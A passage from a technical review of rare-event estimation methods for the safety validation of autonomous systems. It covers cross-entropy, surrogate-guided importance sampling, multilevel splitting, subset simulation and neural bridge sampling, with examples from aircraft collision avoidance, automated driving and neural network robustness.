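"The cross-entropy method" is also the name of an optimization algorithm. Like the estimator, it draws a batch, ranks the draws by score, and refits the distribution to the best ones. But it gives all the best draws equal weight, has no fixed threshold, stops when the level no longer improves, and returns the best point it has found. The flight management tests described earlier used the cross-entropy method to search for failures, not to estimate their probability.

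De Boer and colleagues explain that the optimiser can leave out the weights because its starting distribution is only a convenient place to begin. Estimation needs the weights because the nominal distribution defines the probability the tester wants. To use the optimiser for most likely failure analysis, the tester therefore has to include the nominal probability in the score, as adaptive stress testing does with its reward.

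Dropping the weights also lets the distribution shrink around a single point, which is usually what an optimiser should do. In one test, de Boer and colleagues divided a network of 400 nodes into two groups to maximise the total weight of the links between the groups. Within 22 rounds of 1,000 draws, the optimiser had found the known best division and placed nearly all the probability on it.

The sampling distribution can also shrink too soon. Suppose the optimiser starts from a standard normal distribution, uses Z as the score, and refits both the mean and the standard deviation to the top 10% of samples. Each round reduces the standard deviation to 41% of its previous value, so the mean moves less each time and never passes 2.98. The search would be very unlikely to find a failure that requires Z above 4. De Boer and colleagues recommend moving only part of the way to the new parameters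 in each round, usually 40% to 90%, which slows the shrinkage.

### Aircraft and cars

Kim and Kochenderfer (2016), in *Improving Aircraft Collision Risk Estimation Using the Cross-Entropy Method*, applied the estimator to aircraft encounters. The method learned a proposal that made dangerous encounters more common in simulation, and the weights corrected for this in the estimate of collision risk.

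In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2016), Zhao, Lam and colleagues tested a model of an automated vehicle against human drivers who cut in front of it. They fitted the nominal distribution to lane changes recorded on public roads in a University of Michigan programme. They then used the cross-entropy method to choose how to skew this distribution towards dangerous cut-ins. They estimated the rates of conflicts, crashes and injuries, and reported that 1,000 miles of accelerated simulation contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving.

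In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a complete driving system, including the neural networks that interpret its camera images, on a simulated highway. Their level function was the shortest time to collision during each run. To make the surrounding traffic realistic, they trained a neural network to imitate recorded highway driving. They used *generative adversarial imitation learning*, in which a second network learns to distinguish the imitation from the recordings while the first learns to make the two indistinguishable. They then treated some of the traffic network's parameters as random, so that each draw produced slightly different driving, and used the cross-entropy method to shift the distribution towards parameters that produced dangerous traffic.

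This was 2 to 20 times faster than crude Monte Carlo. The figure isn't directly comparable with the speed-up of 2,000 to 20,000 reported by Zhao and colleagues, who compared simulation with driving on real roads, where most miles are uneventful. O'Kelly and colleagues compared two ways of running the same simulator. Their estimated accident probability is also less reliable because it depends on how the imitation model behaves in near-crashes, and the recordings of ordinary traffic used to train the model contain very few of these.

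### Proposals guided by a surrogate model

When each simulation takes minutes or hours, even a few thousand runs may be too many. One solution is to train a *surrogate*, a fast model that predicts the simulator's result, and use it to decide which simulations to run. The surrogate is usually a *Gaussian process*, which gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty at every point.

A surrogate can also help when the system reports only pass or fail. The cross-entropy method's levels don't work in this case because the method cannot rank runs that all have the same score. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) instead fit a Gaussian process that predicts the probability of failure at each point. Every round adds three real runs: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary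 between safety and failure, and one drawn from the nominal distribution within the predicted failure region. The first two choices initially favour likely disturbances, but this preference fades so that the search eventually covers the whole space.

If the system is deterministic, the final estimate comes from the surrogate. For two disturbances, Moss and colleagues lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the space, add up the nominal density at the points where the surrogate predicts failure, and divide by the total density over the grid. They describe their importance sampling estimate as unbiased, but here it estimates the surrogate's failure probability, not the system's. If the surrogate misses a failure region, this calculation does not correct the error. For systems with random outcomes, they use a self-normalized estimate based on the real results.

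Moss and colleagues tested the method on three artificial problems, each with two disturbances and a known failure probability. Its errors were smaller than those of crude Monte Carlo and an older adaptive method, each of which had up to 252,500 runs. Crude Monte Carlo found no failures in one of the problems. They also applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images, varying the aircraft's angle of approach and its distance from the runway. They said the method was being used to supplement the FAA's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. However, a full grid becomes impractical with more than a few disturbances, and the time needed to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs.

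*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses the same real runs to train the surrogate and to estimate the failure probability, whereas many surrogate methods use a separate set for each. The method draws ten million points from the nominal distribution, which requires no simulation, and weights each by the surrogate's predicted probability of failure. Smoothing these weighted points gives a proposal for the next few real runs. To avoid missing a failure region, the method also takes some draws from the nominal distribution, as in a defensive mixture. This share falls over time, but slowly enough that the nominal draws would cover the whole space if the runs continued indefinitely.

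Their tests had between two and five disturbances:

| Test problem | Disturbances | Failure probability | Real runs until the estimate was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function, four failure regions | 2 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 200 |
| Bending beam | 4 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 75 |
| Twisting shaft | 5 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | under 100 |

Crude Monte Carlo would need about 21 million runs to estimate the shaft's failure probability to within 10%. On the artificial function, the five starting points missed three of the four failure regions, but the method had found all four after 45 runs.

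The final estimate combines the surrogate's failure probability, calculated from many draws that take little compute, with a correction based on the real runs where the surrogate's prediction was wrong. Renganathan and Booth say this removes the surrogate's bias, but the correction uses the runs that trained the surrogate. A Gaussian process with no allowance for noise, as in their formulas, passes exactly through its training points, so its predictions there are always right and the correction is zero, except perhaps for the newest batch. The good results therefore probably come more from the surrogate being accurate in a few dimensions than from the correction. Keeping some runs out of the training set would give a real check. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that both the surrogate and the smoothing scale poorly to many disturbances.

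### Several failure modes and many dimensions

A single fitted distribution can concentrate on one failure mode and miss the others, as a cross-entropy proposal did in the pendulum simulation discussed later. The natural remedy is a mixture with one component for each mode, but the tester seldom knows how many modes there are.

*Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) presents Safe-ICE, a method that starts with 20 components and applies a penalty that shrinks the share of weak ones until they disappear. Safe-ICE extends an improved cross-entropy method that replaces the hard cut-off between the best runs and the rest with a gradual one, so every run contributes to the fit. It also begins with a heavy-tailed distribution, which makes extreme draws more common and helps to find distant failure modes, then gradually replaces it with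 the usual light-tailed one.

Each test was run 50 times with 1,000 draws per round. On a problem with four failure modes, the improved method's average estimate in the rarest tabulated case was off by 58% with four components but only 3.7% with two. Safe-ICE was off by 1.5% and needed about three rounds instead of seven to twelve. Using as many components as there are modes can therefore give a worse estimate than using fewer, perhaps because some components have too few useful draws to fit them.

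Estimates can vary little between runs and still be wrong, as a problem with three modes shows. In the hardest case, the estimates from the improved method with three components varied by only 7%, but their average was 24% off because the method kept missing the third mode. Safe-ICE's estimates varied by 15%, but their average was only 8% off.

On two more realistic problems, each with ten random inputs, the gains were smaller. For heat conduction through a plate with uneven material, where the failure probability is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, Safe-ICE's estimates varied by 3.5%, while the improved method's varied by 4.4% with one component and 30% with three. The main benefit of Safe-ICE was therefore that users didn't have to guess the right number of components. Gao and Karniadakis say that the heavy-tailed part helps little in high dimensions, where nearly all the nominal probability lies in a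 thin shell around the origin. The heavy-tailed part has also disappeared by the final round, so it doesn't limit the final weights as a defensive mixture would.

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) addresses both problems by using several proposals. The algorithm selects the best draws from each proposal separately, so one that reaches failure early cannot crowd out the others. It then assigns each draw to the proposal most likely to have produced it and refits each proposal by the cross-entropy formula. It computes the weights from the combined density of all the proposals. To keep the fit stable in many dimensions, it blends each new covariance matrix, which describes the proposal's spread in every direction, with the previous matrix and with one that has equal spread in every direction. When the effective sample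 size is low, it also makes the weights more even before fitting.

They compared this with an older method that also combines the cross-entropy method with several proposals. The table gives the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the true probability, with 200 draws from each proposal per round:

| Test problem | Failure probability | Proposals | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
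| Three failure regions | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 6 | 37% | 3.3% |
| Four failure regions | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 180% | 3.5% |
| Many scattered regions | 7.3 × 10⁻² | 30 | 3.9% | 3.5% |

The improvement is largest on the problem with four failure regions. Only two of the regions contain a most likely failure point. In the run Helal and Elvira plot, the older method found just those two, while the new one found all four. On the scattered regions, failures are common enough for both methods to find them. With 50 draws from each proposal, the older method had about half the error of the new one.

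The high-dimensional test has a flat boundary and a failure probability of 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ regardless of the number of disturbances. With 80 disturbances, the older method's estimate was about twice the true value. The new method's basic estimate was 2.13 × 10⁻⁴, and it varied by 6.5% between runs. The new method used 15,000 draws in each of seven to nine rounds. Crude Monte Carlo would need about a million draws for the same precision.

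A standard normal distribution centred on the design point would reach a 10% relative error with about 390 draws in any number of dimensions. The adaptive method needs far more draws because it has to learn the direction of failure and the spread of its proposals. Each of the five proposals has its own covariance matrix, which has 3,240 separate entries for 80 disturbances. Keeping the nominal spread would leave only 80 numbers to learn for each proposal.

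## Splitting: cloning the runs that come closest to failure

Splitting avoids fitting a proposal, which gets harder as the number of disturbances grows. It draws every disturbance from the nominal distribution, copies the runs that come closest to failure, and counts each copy as a fraction of a run. The tester needs a level function, like the one the cross-entropy method uses, and a simulator that can restart from a saved state, but doesn't need a formula for p(x).

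### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Choose a rising series of levels L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ, where reaching the last one means failure. A run cannot fail without passing the earlier levels, so

p = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(Lₘ | Lₘ₋₁)

where P(L₂ | L₁) is the probability that a run that has reached L₁ also reaches L₂. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, illustrates this with coin tosses. Twenty heads in a row have a probability of about one in a million, but each further head has a probability of one half.

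*Fixed-level splitting* estimates the factors one after another:

1. Start N runs from the nominal distribution, and stop each one when it reaches L₁ or ends safely.
2. Save the state of every run that reached L₁. The share that got there is the estimate of P(L₁).
3. Start N new runs from the saved states, choosing among them at random.
4. Repeat for each level, then multiply the shares together.

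The saved state must include everything the simulator needs to restart, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) specifies. With a simulator controlled by random seeds, like the one used for ACAS X, the tester could instead replay the seeds up to the point where the run crossed the level.

After that point, each copy needs fresh randomness. A copy that keeps its parent's seeds will repeat its parent's run exactly, so ten copies will contain no more information than one. If the simulator is deterministic and only the starting settings are random, copying a run halfway through is useless, and the tester has to vary those settings instead, as subset simulation does.

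Suppose the failure probability is one in a million, and six levels are spaced so that a run at each level has a 10% chance of reaching the next. With 1,000 runs per level, the squared relative error of each factor is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, by the crude Monte Carlo formula. If the errors at different levels are independent, the squared relative errors approximately add up:

relative error ≈ √(6 × 0.009) ≈ 23%

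Crude Monte Carlo would need about 18 million runs for the same accuracy, compared with 6,000 here. Most of the 6,000 are also shorter than a full run, because they start partway through.

The spacing of the levels matters, but not very much. If each level has probability ρ, reaching a relative error of ε takes about m²(1 − ρ)/(ρε²) runs in total. For a failure probability of one in a million and an error of 10%:

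| Probability of reaching the next level | Levels | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 32,400 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 89,100 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 400,000 |
| 0.000001 (crude Monte Carlo) | 1 | 100 million |

The number of levels grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so the total number of runs grows with the square of that logarithm. For a failure probability of one in a billion, nine levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, would need about 73,000 runs, while crude Monte Carlo would need 100 billion.

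These figures are optimistic because the errors are seldom independent. Copies share ancestors, so an unusual run that survives an early level can influence all the later levels. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, derives an approximate formula that includes these correlations. In the example, the relative error would be 23% with independent errors and 57% with perfectly correlated ones. Breitung also repeated one estimate 500 times and found that the results were strongly skewed but their logarithms were close to normally distributed, so it is better to calculate a confidence interval from the logarithms.

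### Letting the runs set the levels

Testers rarely know in advance where to put the levels. If the levels are too far apart, no run may reach the next one. Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader published an adaptive version in 2007 that sets them from the runs themselves. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, describe it for simulations that move in time steps:

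1. Complete n runs and record the highest level each one reached.
2. Set the current level at the k-th lowest of these scores, and discard every run that never got above it.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The copy follows the survivor until it first passes the current level, then continues with fresh disturbances.
4. Repeat until the current level passes the failure threshold.

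The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round, multiplied by the share of the final runs that fail.

Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, proved that the adaptive version is as precise as a fixed-level version with optimally placed levels. The tester can discard as few as one run per round. With 1,000 runs, each round then multiplies the estimate by 0.999, so it reaches one in a million after about 13,800 rounds. Under ideal conditions the relative error is √(ln(1/p)/n), where p is the failure probability and n is the number of runs kept in each round, or about 12% in this example. Using six levels, each reached by a tenth of the runs from the level before, would take about 23,500 simulated runs to match this accuracy, compared with 14,800 when discarding one at a time. But those rounds have to happen one after another,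 whereas discarding many runs at once lets the tester simulate their replacements in parallel.

Bréhier and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased for any level function, any number of runs and any k. Fixed-level splitting is also unbiased. The proof for the adaptive version requires discarding all runs tied at the current level, even if there are more than k of them. Ties happen when a copy branches off at its parent's highest point and never gets any higher, so both have the same score.

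A small programming mistake in handling ties can make the estimate badly wrong. Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle that drifts downwards but has a 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ probability of reaching an upper barrier first. A version that always discarded exactly one run, even when there were ties, gave an average estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻¹², nearly 90 times too low. Shorter time steps reduce the error because they make ties less common.

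### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced *subset simulation* in 2001 to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in an earthquake. The method uses adaptive levels, but it treats the whole sequence of disturbances as one point and makes new points by slightly changing old ones, rather than restarting runs partway through. This also makes it suitable for deterministic simulators.

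These changes use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which can also supply failures for fitting a proposal. A rule accepts or rejects each small random change so that, in the long run, the samples visit each region in proportion to its probability under a target distribution. Here the target is the nominal distribution restricted to runs beyond the current level.

With 1,000 runs per level, subset simulation works as follows:

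1. Draw 1,000 complete runs from the nominal distribution and rank them by the level function.
2. Set the level so that the best 100 are beyond it.
3. Starting from each of these 100, make nine new runs by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which brings the total back to 1,000.
4. Repeat until at least 10% of the runs fail. The estimate is 0.1 for every level used, multiplied together, times the share of the last 1,000 runs that fail.

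Au and Beck's rule proposes a new value for every disturbance and accepts or rejects each change separately, according to that disturbance's nominal density. It then simulates the altered run and keeps it if it is still beyond the level; otherwise, it counts the old run again. Suppose there are 1,000 standard normal disturbances and the proposed changes have a standard deviation of 1. If the rule accepted or rejected all the changes together, it would almost always reject them, because the density would typically fall by a factor of around e⁵⁰⁰. By deciding on each change separately, it accepts about 70% of them.

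Small changes produce nearly identical runs, while large ones usually produce runs that fall back below the level, so the old run is repeated. Zuev recommends adjusting the size of the changes until the simulator step accepts between 30% and 50% of the altered runs.

In Zuev's example, a system with two disturbances has a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. Subset simulation used 9,100 runs and gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. The relative error would be about 30% if the samples were independent, but successive samples resemble each other, so the real error is larger. An estimate 58% too high is therefore unsurprising, and it is still useful if only the order of magnitude matters. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 100 billion runs for a relative error of 30%.

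Subset simulation has some bias. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that the guarantee of unbiased estimates for this kind of splitting assumes perfect sampling at every level, which a limited number of Markov chain steps cannot provide. Taking more steps and more samples reduces it. Breitung objects that users usually ignore the bias because it disappears in very large samples, even though errors could build up from one level to the next.

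### The choice of level function

The level function determines which runs get copied. The ideal choice is h(s), the chance of failure from state s, or any function that ranks states in the same order. With such a function, all runs that have just reached a level have about the same chance of failing, so it matters little which ones the algorithm copies.

The earlier example of a drone drifting away from a wall has such a level function, because the chance of failure depends only on the distance to the wall. Splitting would need roughly 45,000 short runs to estimate that failure probability to within 10%, compared with 1.3 billion runs for crude Monte Carlo and 15 for Siegmund's tilt. Unlike the tilt, splitting doesn't require the exact probability of each step, only the drone's position.

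With a poor level function, runs with the same score can have very different chances of failing. Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle that can travel from one valley to another by an upper or a lower route. At the lowest temperature they tabulated, the probability of crossing was about 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹, and the upper route accounted for about three quarters of it. They ran adaptive splitting six million times, with 100 particles each time, and compared two level functions.

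When the level function was the distance from the starting point, the successful repetitions divided about equally between the two routes. When it was the horizontal position, which ignores any height gained on the upper route, 99% of the successful repetitions found only the lower route. Their estimates averaged 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹, less than a third of the true value. About one in 2,500 found only the upper route, with estimates averaging 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than 2,000 times too high. The average over all repetitions was about right, as the proof guarantees, but a tester who ran the algorithm a few times would almost certainly get too low an estimate.

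Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate with several level functions. Since each gives an unbiased estimate, their confidence intervals should overlap once there are enough repetitions. In an even colder case, six million repetitions were not enough for the intervals to overlap.

Breitung shows how a level function can steer subset simulation away from the main failure mode. Two standard normal disturbances affect a system, which fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first failure mode has a probability of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the second only 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Each disturbance has a safety margin that reaches zero at failure, and the smaller of the two determines the level. As the first disturbance grows, its margin falls slowly until 3.5 and then steeply. The second margin falls steeply until 2 and then slowly. The exact normal probabilities show what happens to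 the runs at each level:

| Share of all runs beyond the level | Safety margin at the level | Share of these in the direction of the main failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.27 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.19 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.11 | 50% |
| 0.0032% (failures) | 0 | 99% |

Breitung used 500 samples per level and kept 50. At the second level, an average of only 0.5 of those 50 runs would be heading towards the main failure mode. If none is, later samples are unlikely to reach that mode, and the estimate will be near 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, more than 100 times too low. A third of the runs heading towards the main failure mode at that level fail, compared with only about one in 35,000 of the others, although both groups have the same score. If the margins were the distances to 4 and 5, the main failure mode would dominate at every level and the problem would disappear.

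*Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) confirmed the true probability with 100 million crude Monte Carlo samples. In most runs, its own surrogate-model method also underestimated the failure probability at first. Breitung reports a similar hundredfold error after replacing one margin with an S-shaped curve that reaches zero at the same point. That example is less convincing because the formula as printed would rank runs correctly and lead the samples towards the main failure mode.

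Losing a failure mode does not always bias the estimate. Breitung also tested a system with four identical failure modes, and only 9 of 50 repetitions found all four. The missing modes should not by themselves bias the estimate, although Breitung warns that they could make it too low. The four modes are symmetric, so a run at a given level has the same chance of failing whichever mode it is heading toward, and the first level counts runs from all four directions. The missing modes still matter to engineers who want to know how the system fails.

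Breitung concludes that subset simulation should be used only when another method can check the result. The manual for *Subset sampling method* in OpenTURNS, a reliability software library, now includes a warning about such counterexamples. Researchers have also tried to make the method more robust. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, propose a version for cases where the samples cannot move freely between regions. Yang, Cao, Au and colleagues, in *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, examine how the formula for each component's margin affects the result.

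Sometimes there is no obvious level function. For example, a language model's answer either breaks a policy or doesn't. *SCARCE* (2026) learns a level function from data. A neural network maps each case to a point in space, and the score measures how close that point is to the region of known failures.

### Neural networks and a real driving system

Webb and colleagues used splitting to estimate how often small random changes to an input make a neural network give the wrong answer. They first chose a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, because formal verification had already shown which of 500 properties it could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that could be violated, and none of the other 328. Crude Monte Carlo missed the eight rarest violations, even with ten billion samples. A typical estimate took about three seconds with splitting, compared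 with three minutes with crude Monte Carlo.

If no violation is possible, splitting would keep setting higher levels forever without reaching failure. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. The estimate can only fall as levels are added, so continuing could not bring it back above that minimum. Stopping this way does not prove that no violation exists, which formal verification can do.

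The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with crude Monte Carlo whenever that was feasible. However, Webb and colleagues used up to 2,000 Markov chain steps for each sample at each level. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps, as in the collision test, one level requires ten million evaluations. That is practical for a small neural network but not for a driving simulator that takes seconds per run. Their nominal distribution also treats all allowed changes as equally likely, so the results measure robustness to random noise and don't show how easily an attacker could fool the network.

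In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha applied the method to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system. They simulated ten seconds of highway driving with five other vehicles, and varied the weather, the starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour. The level function was the shortest time to collision during the run, and anything under 0.1 seconds counted as a failure. About one in 10,000 simulations failed, which they convert to one failure per 1,250 miles.

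Splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with crude Monte Carlo, but only for events rarer than one in 1,000. For more common events, crude Monte Carlo was more efficient. With independent runs and a conditional probability of 0.1 at each level, the formula above would predict a reduction by a factor of about 70 at a failure probability of one in 10,000. The actual reduction was probably smaller because Markov chain steps require extra simulations and produce similar samples.

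The paper's claimed hundredfold reduction in simulations comes from a second stage, in which Norden and colleagues trained a neural network on the failures that splitting had found and used it as a proposal for importance sampling. Splitting needs no initial guess about where failures are, and importance sampling can then draw independent runs. But if splitting misses a failure mode, the proposal will probably miss it too.

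In the failures, direct sunlight or heavy rain made the vision system's estimates of the car ahead or the lane markings uncertain. In one crash, the vision system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planner did not account for this and accelerated into that car. Testing either component separately would not have revealed the problem. The failure rate is less certain than these findings because the simulation had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use, and did not model the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention.

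In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, some practitioners said their companies already used subset simulation and Markov chain Monte Carlo in scenario testing. They saw the large number of variables in each scenario as a key limitation.

### Replacing levels with a smooth sequence

A hard level treats a run just below it the same as one that is nowhere near it. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the levels with a gradual penalty. Let d(x) be how far a run is from failing, with d(x) = 0 if it fails. The method samples from a series of distributions proportional to

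gₖ(x) = p(x) exp(−βₖ d(x))

where β starts at zero and increases. At zero this is the nominal distribution, and as β grows it approaches the failure distribution. The algorithm chooses each new β from the current samples, much as adaptive splitting chooses its levels.

Let Zₖ be the total of gₖ(x) over all x, so Z₀ is 1. The failure probability is the product of the ratios Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁, multiplied by the share of the final samples that fail. *Bridge sampling* estimates each ratio using samples from both neighbouring distributions:

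Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = (average of √(gₖ/gₖ₋₁) over samples from k − 1) ÷ (average of √(gₖ₋₁/gₖ) over samples from k)

This works because the first average times Zₖ₋₁ and the second average times Zₖ both equal the total of √(gₖ₋₁gₖ). The estimate is accurate when the two distributions overlap well.

The gradual penalty also lets the sampler use gradients, which measure how a small change in each disturbance would affect d(x). Markov chain steps can then move towards failure instead of moving at random. Finally, a neural network called a *normalizing flow* learns a reversible transformation that makes each distribution look like a standard normal. This increases the overlap between the distributions and makes sampling easier when failures lie in a thin or oddly shaped region.

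Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem. Taking square roots of their reported errors gives these relative errors:

| Test | Failure probability | Crude Monte Carlo | Adaptive splitting | Bridge sampling without the flow | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
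| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing controller 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing controller 2 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling had the lowest error on every problem. Splitting did well on the artificial function and on both rockets, even though each rocket simulation had 100 wind-gust disturbances. On the racing controllers, it was barely better than crude Monte Carlo.

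In the hill-climbing test, splitting appears to do worse than crude Monte Carlo, but each figure comes from only ten trials. With at most 100,000 simulations, the expected error of crude Monte Carlo would be about 79%, so its measured error of 49% was probably luck. Splitting still gained little, because the failures form a thin, curved region that is hard to explore with small random steps. The controller had passed formal verification for cars starting at rest, but it sometimes failed when Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed.

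The two racing controllers had almost identical average scores, 903 and 899, but the first was about 2.6 times as likely to have a very bad run. Two million crude Monte Carlo simulations, each taking up to a minute, produced only about 50 such runs for the first controller and 19 for the second. The racing simulator does not provide gradients, so Sinha and colleagues estimated them with a Gaussian process surrogate.

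## What the search computes and what the estimators compute

Importance sampling, the cross-entropy method and splitting estimate a probability, while adaptive stress testing returns a single failure path. Their calculations are nearly the same. Where several disturbances are possible, the estimators add up the probabilities of the failures that each could lead to, and adaptive stress testing keeps only the most likely failure.

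### Adding and maximizing

Suppose the disturbances are discrete and nothing else in the simulator is random, so each disturbance x takes the run from state s to a single next state s′. The chance of failure from a state, which defines the ideal importance sampling proposal, is then

h(s) = Σ p(x | s) h(s′)

Now let V(s) be the logarithm of the probability of the most likely failure path from s. It follows a similar rule:

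V(s) = max over x of [log p(x | s) + V(s′)]

where V is 0 in a failure state and minus infinity after a safe ending. This is the return that a perfect optimizer would reach in adaptive stress testing if failures earned no bonus and the reward ruled out every safe run.

The failure distribution is the nominal probability of each failure path divided by the failure probability, which is the same for every path. Dividing by it doesn't change which path is most probable, so the search can find the peak of the failure distribution without knowing the failure probability, which the estimators compute. Lipkis and Agogino show in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that adaptive stress testing converges on this peak or on a local one.

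### Twenty switches

A small example shows how much the two answers can differ. A system has 20 independent switches, each on with probability 0.1. It fails if the first five are all on, or if at least eight of the 20 are on.

| | First five on | Eight or more on |
|---|---|---|
| Failure paths | 32,768 | 910,596 |
| Probability of the likeliest path | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total probability | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.16 × 10⁻⁴ |

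The most likely failure path has the first five switches on and the other 15 off. A path with eight switches on is 729 times less probable, because each extra switch divides the probability by nine. But there are 125,970 ways to choose eight switches out of 20, so failures with eight or more on are about 42 times as probable in total as failures with the first five on. With the overlap counted once, the failure probability is 4.24 × 10⁻⁴, about 206 times the probability of the most likely path.

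Having the search return more paths would hardly help. The 121 most probable failure paths all have the first five switches on, with at most two others, and together account for less than 2% of the failure probability. Lipkis and Agogino describe the same problem in adaptive stress testing, where the best paths found with enough training are all minor variations of the optimum.

The most likely path is also unlike a typical failure. Among real failures, each of the first five switches is on about 42% of the time and each of the others about 40%. Fixing the fault in the first five switches would reduce the failure probability by only 2%.

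To see what typical failures look like, the engineer needs random draws from the failure distribution. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) generates such draws for a pendulum balanced upright, a car at a crosswalk and a lunar lander. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo guided by gradients, and starts several chains from different points because a single chain can stay in one failure mode. The draws don't directly give the failure probability, because the algorithm only compares one path with another and the failure probability cancels from the comparison.

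### A temperature between the two

A single formula connects the sum and the maximum. For any positive number T, define

V_T(s) = T log Σ exp([log p(x | s) + V_T(s′)] / T)

with the same end values as V. Dividing by T and taking exponentials gives

exp(V_T(s)/T) = Σ p(x | s)^(1/T) exp(V_T(s′)/T)

If we expand this equation to the end of every run, exp(V_T/T) is the sum, over all failure paths, of each path's probability raised to the power 1/T. At T = 1, this sum is the total probability of failure, h, so V₁ = log h. As T approaches zero, the largest term dominates the sum, and V_T approaches the search value V.

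Physicists would call T a temperature. Rahme and Adams (2019), in *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning*, derive this kind of sum for any reward, and the formula above is the case where the reward is log p(x | s). The switches show what happens as the temperature falls:

| Temperature T | exp(V_T) at the start | Share of the sum from paths with eight or more on |
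|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ (failure probability) | 98% |
| 0.75 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 17% |
| 0.25 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00004% |
| approaching 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ (likeliest path) | 0% |

At T = 0.5, the formula squares every probability. A path that was 729 times less likely than the best one now gets 531,441 times less weight, and there are too few such paths to make up for the difference.

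Rahme and Adams use a small decision tree to illustrate the effect of the number of outcomes. One first move leads to two equally good outcomes and another leads to only one such outcome. Taking the maximum over outcomes gives both moves the same value, but summing over outcomes gives the first move twice the value of the second at every temperature.

For normally distributed disturbances, raising the density to the power 1/T is the same as multiplying the variance by T, apart from a constant factor. Lowering the temperature T is therefore like weakening the noise, which is why rare failures cluster around the most likely path when noise is weak.

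Some reinforcement learning algorithms already use the softened maximum. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes one called soft Q-learning, which becomes ordinary Q-learning as the temperature goes to zero. With log p(x | s) as the reward and a temperature of 1, its target would be log h instead of the most likely failure. The learned value would only be approximate, though, and an error of 2.3 in log h is a factor-of-ten error in the probability. The target also equals log h only if each disturbance determines the next state. If other randomness remains, h averages over the possible next states, but soft Q-learning would average log h, which is not the same as taking the logarithm of the average.

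### Why a density is not a probability

When disturbances vary continuously, any exact sequence has probability zero, so the search ranks paths by probability density instead. A density is a probability per unit of disturbance, so its value depends on the units.

The 36-second near-collision that Lee and colleagues found in ACAS X had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which they call an "unnormalized measure of likelihood". A probability that small would mean that the failure almost never happens, and Lipkis and Agogino warn that people can easily mistake such numbers for evidence of exceptionally low risk.

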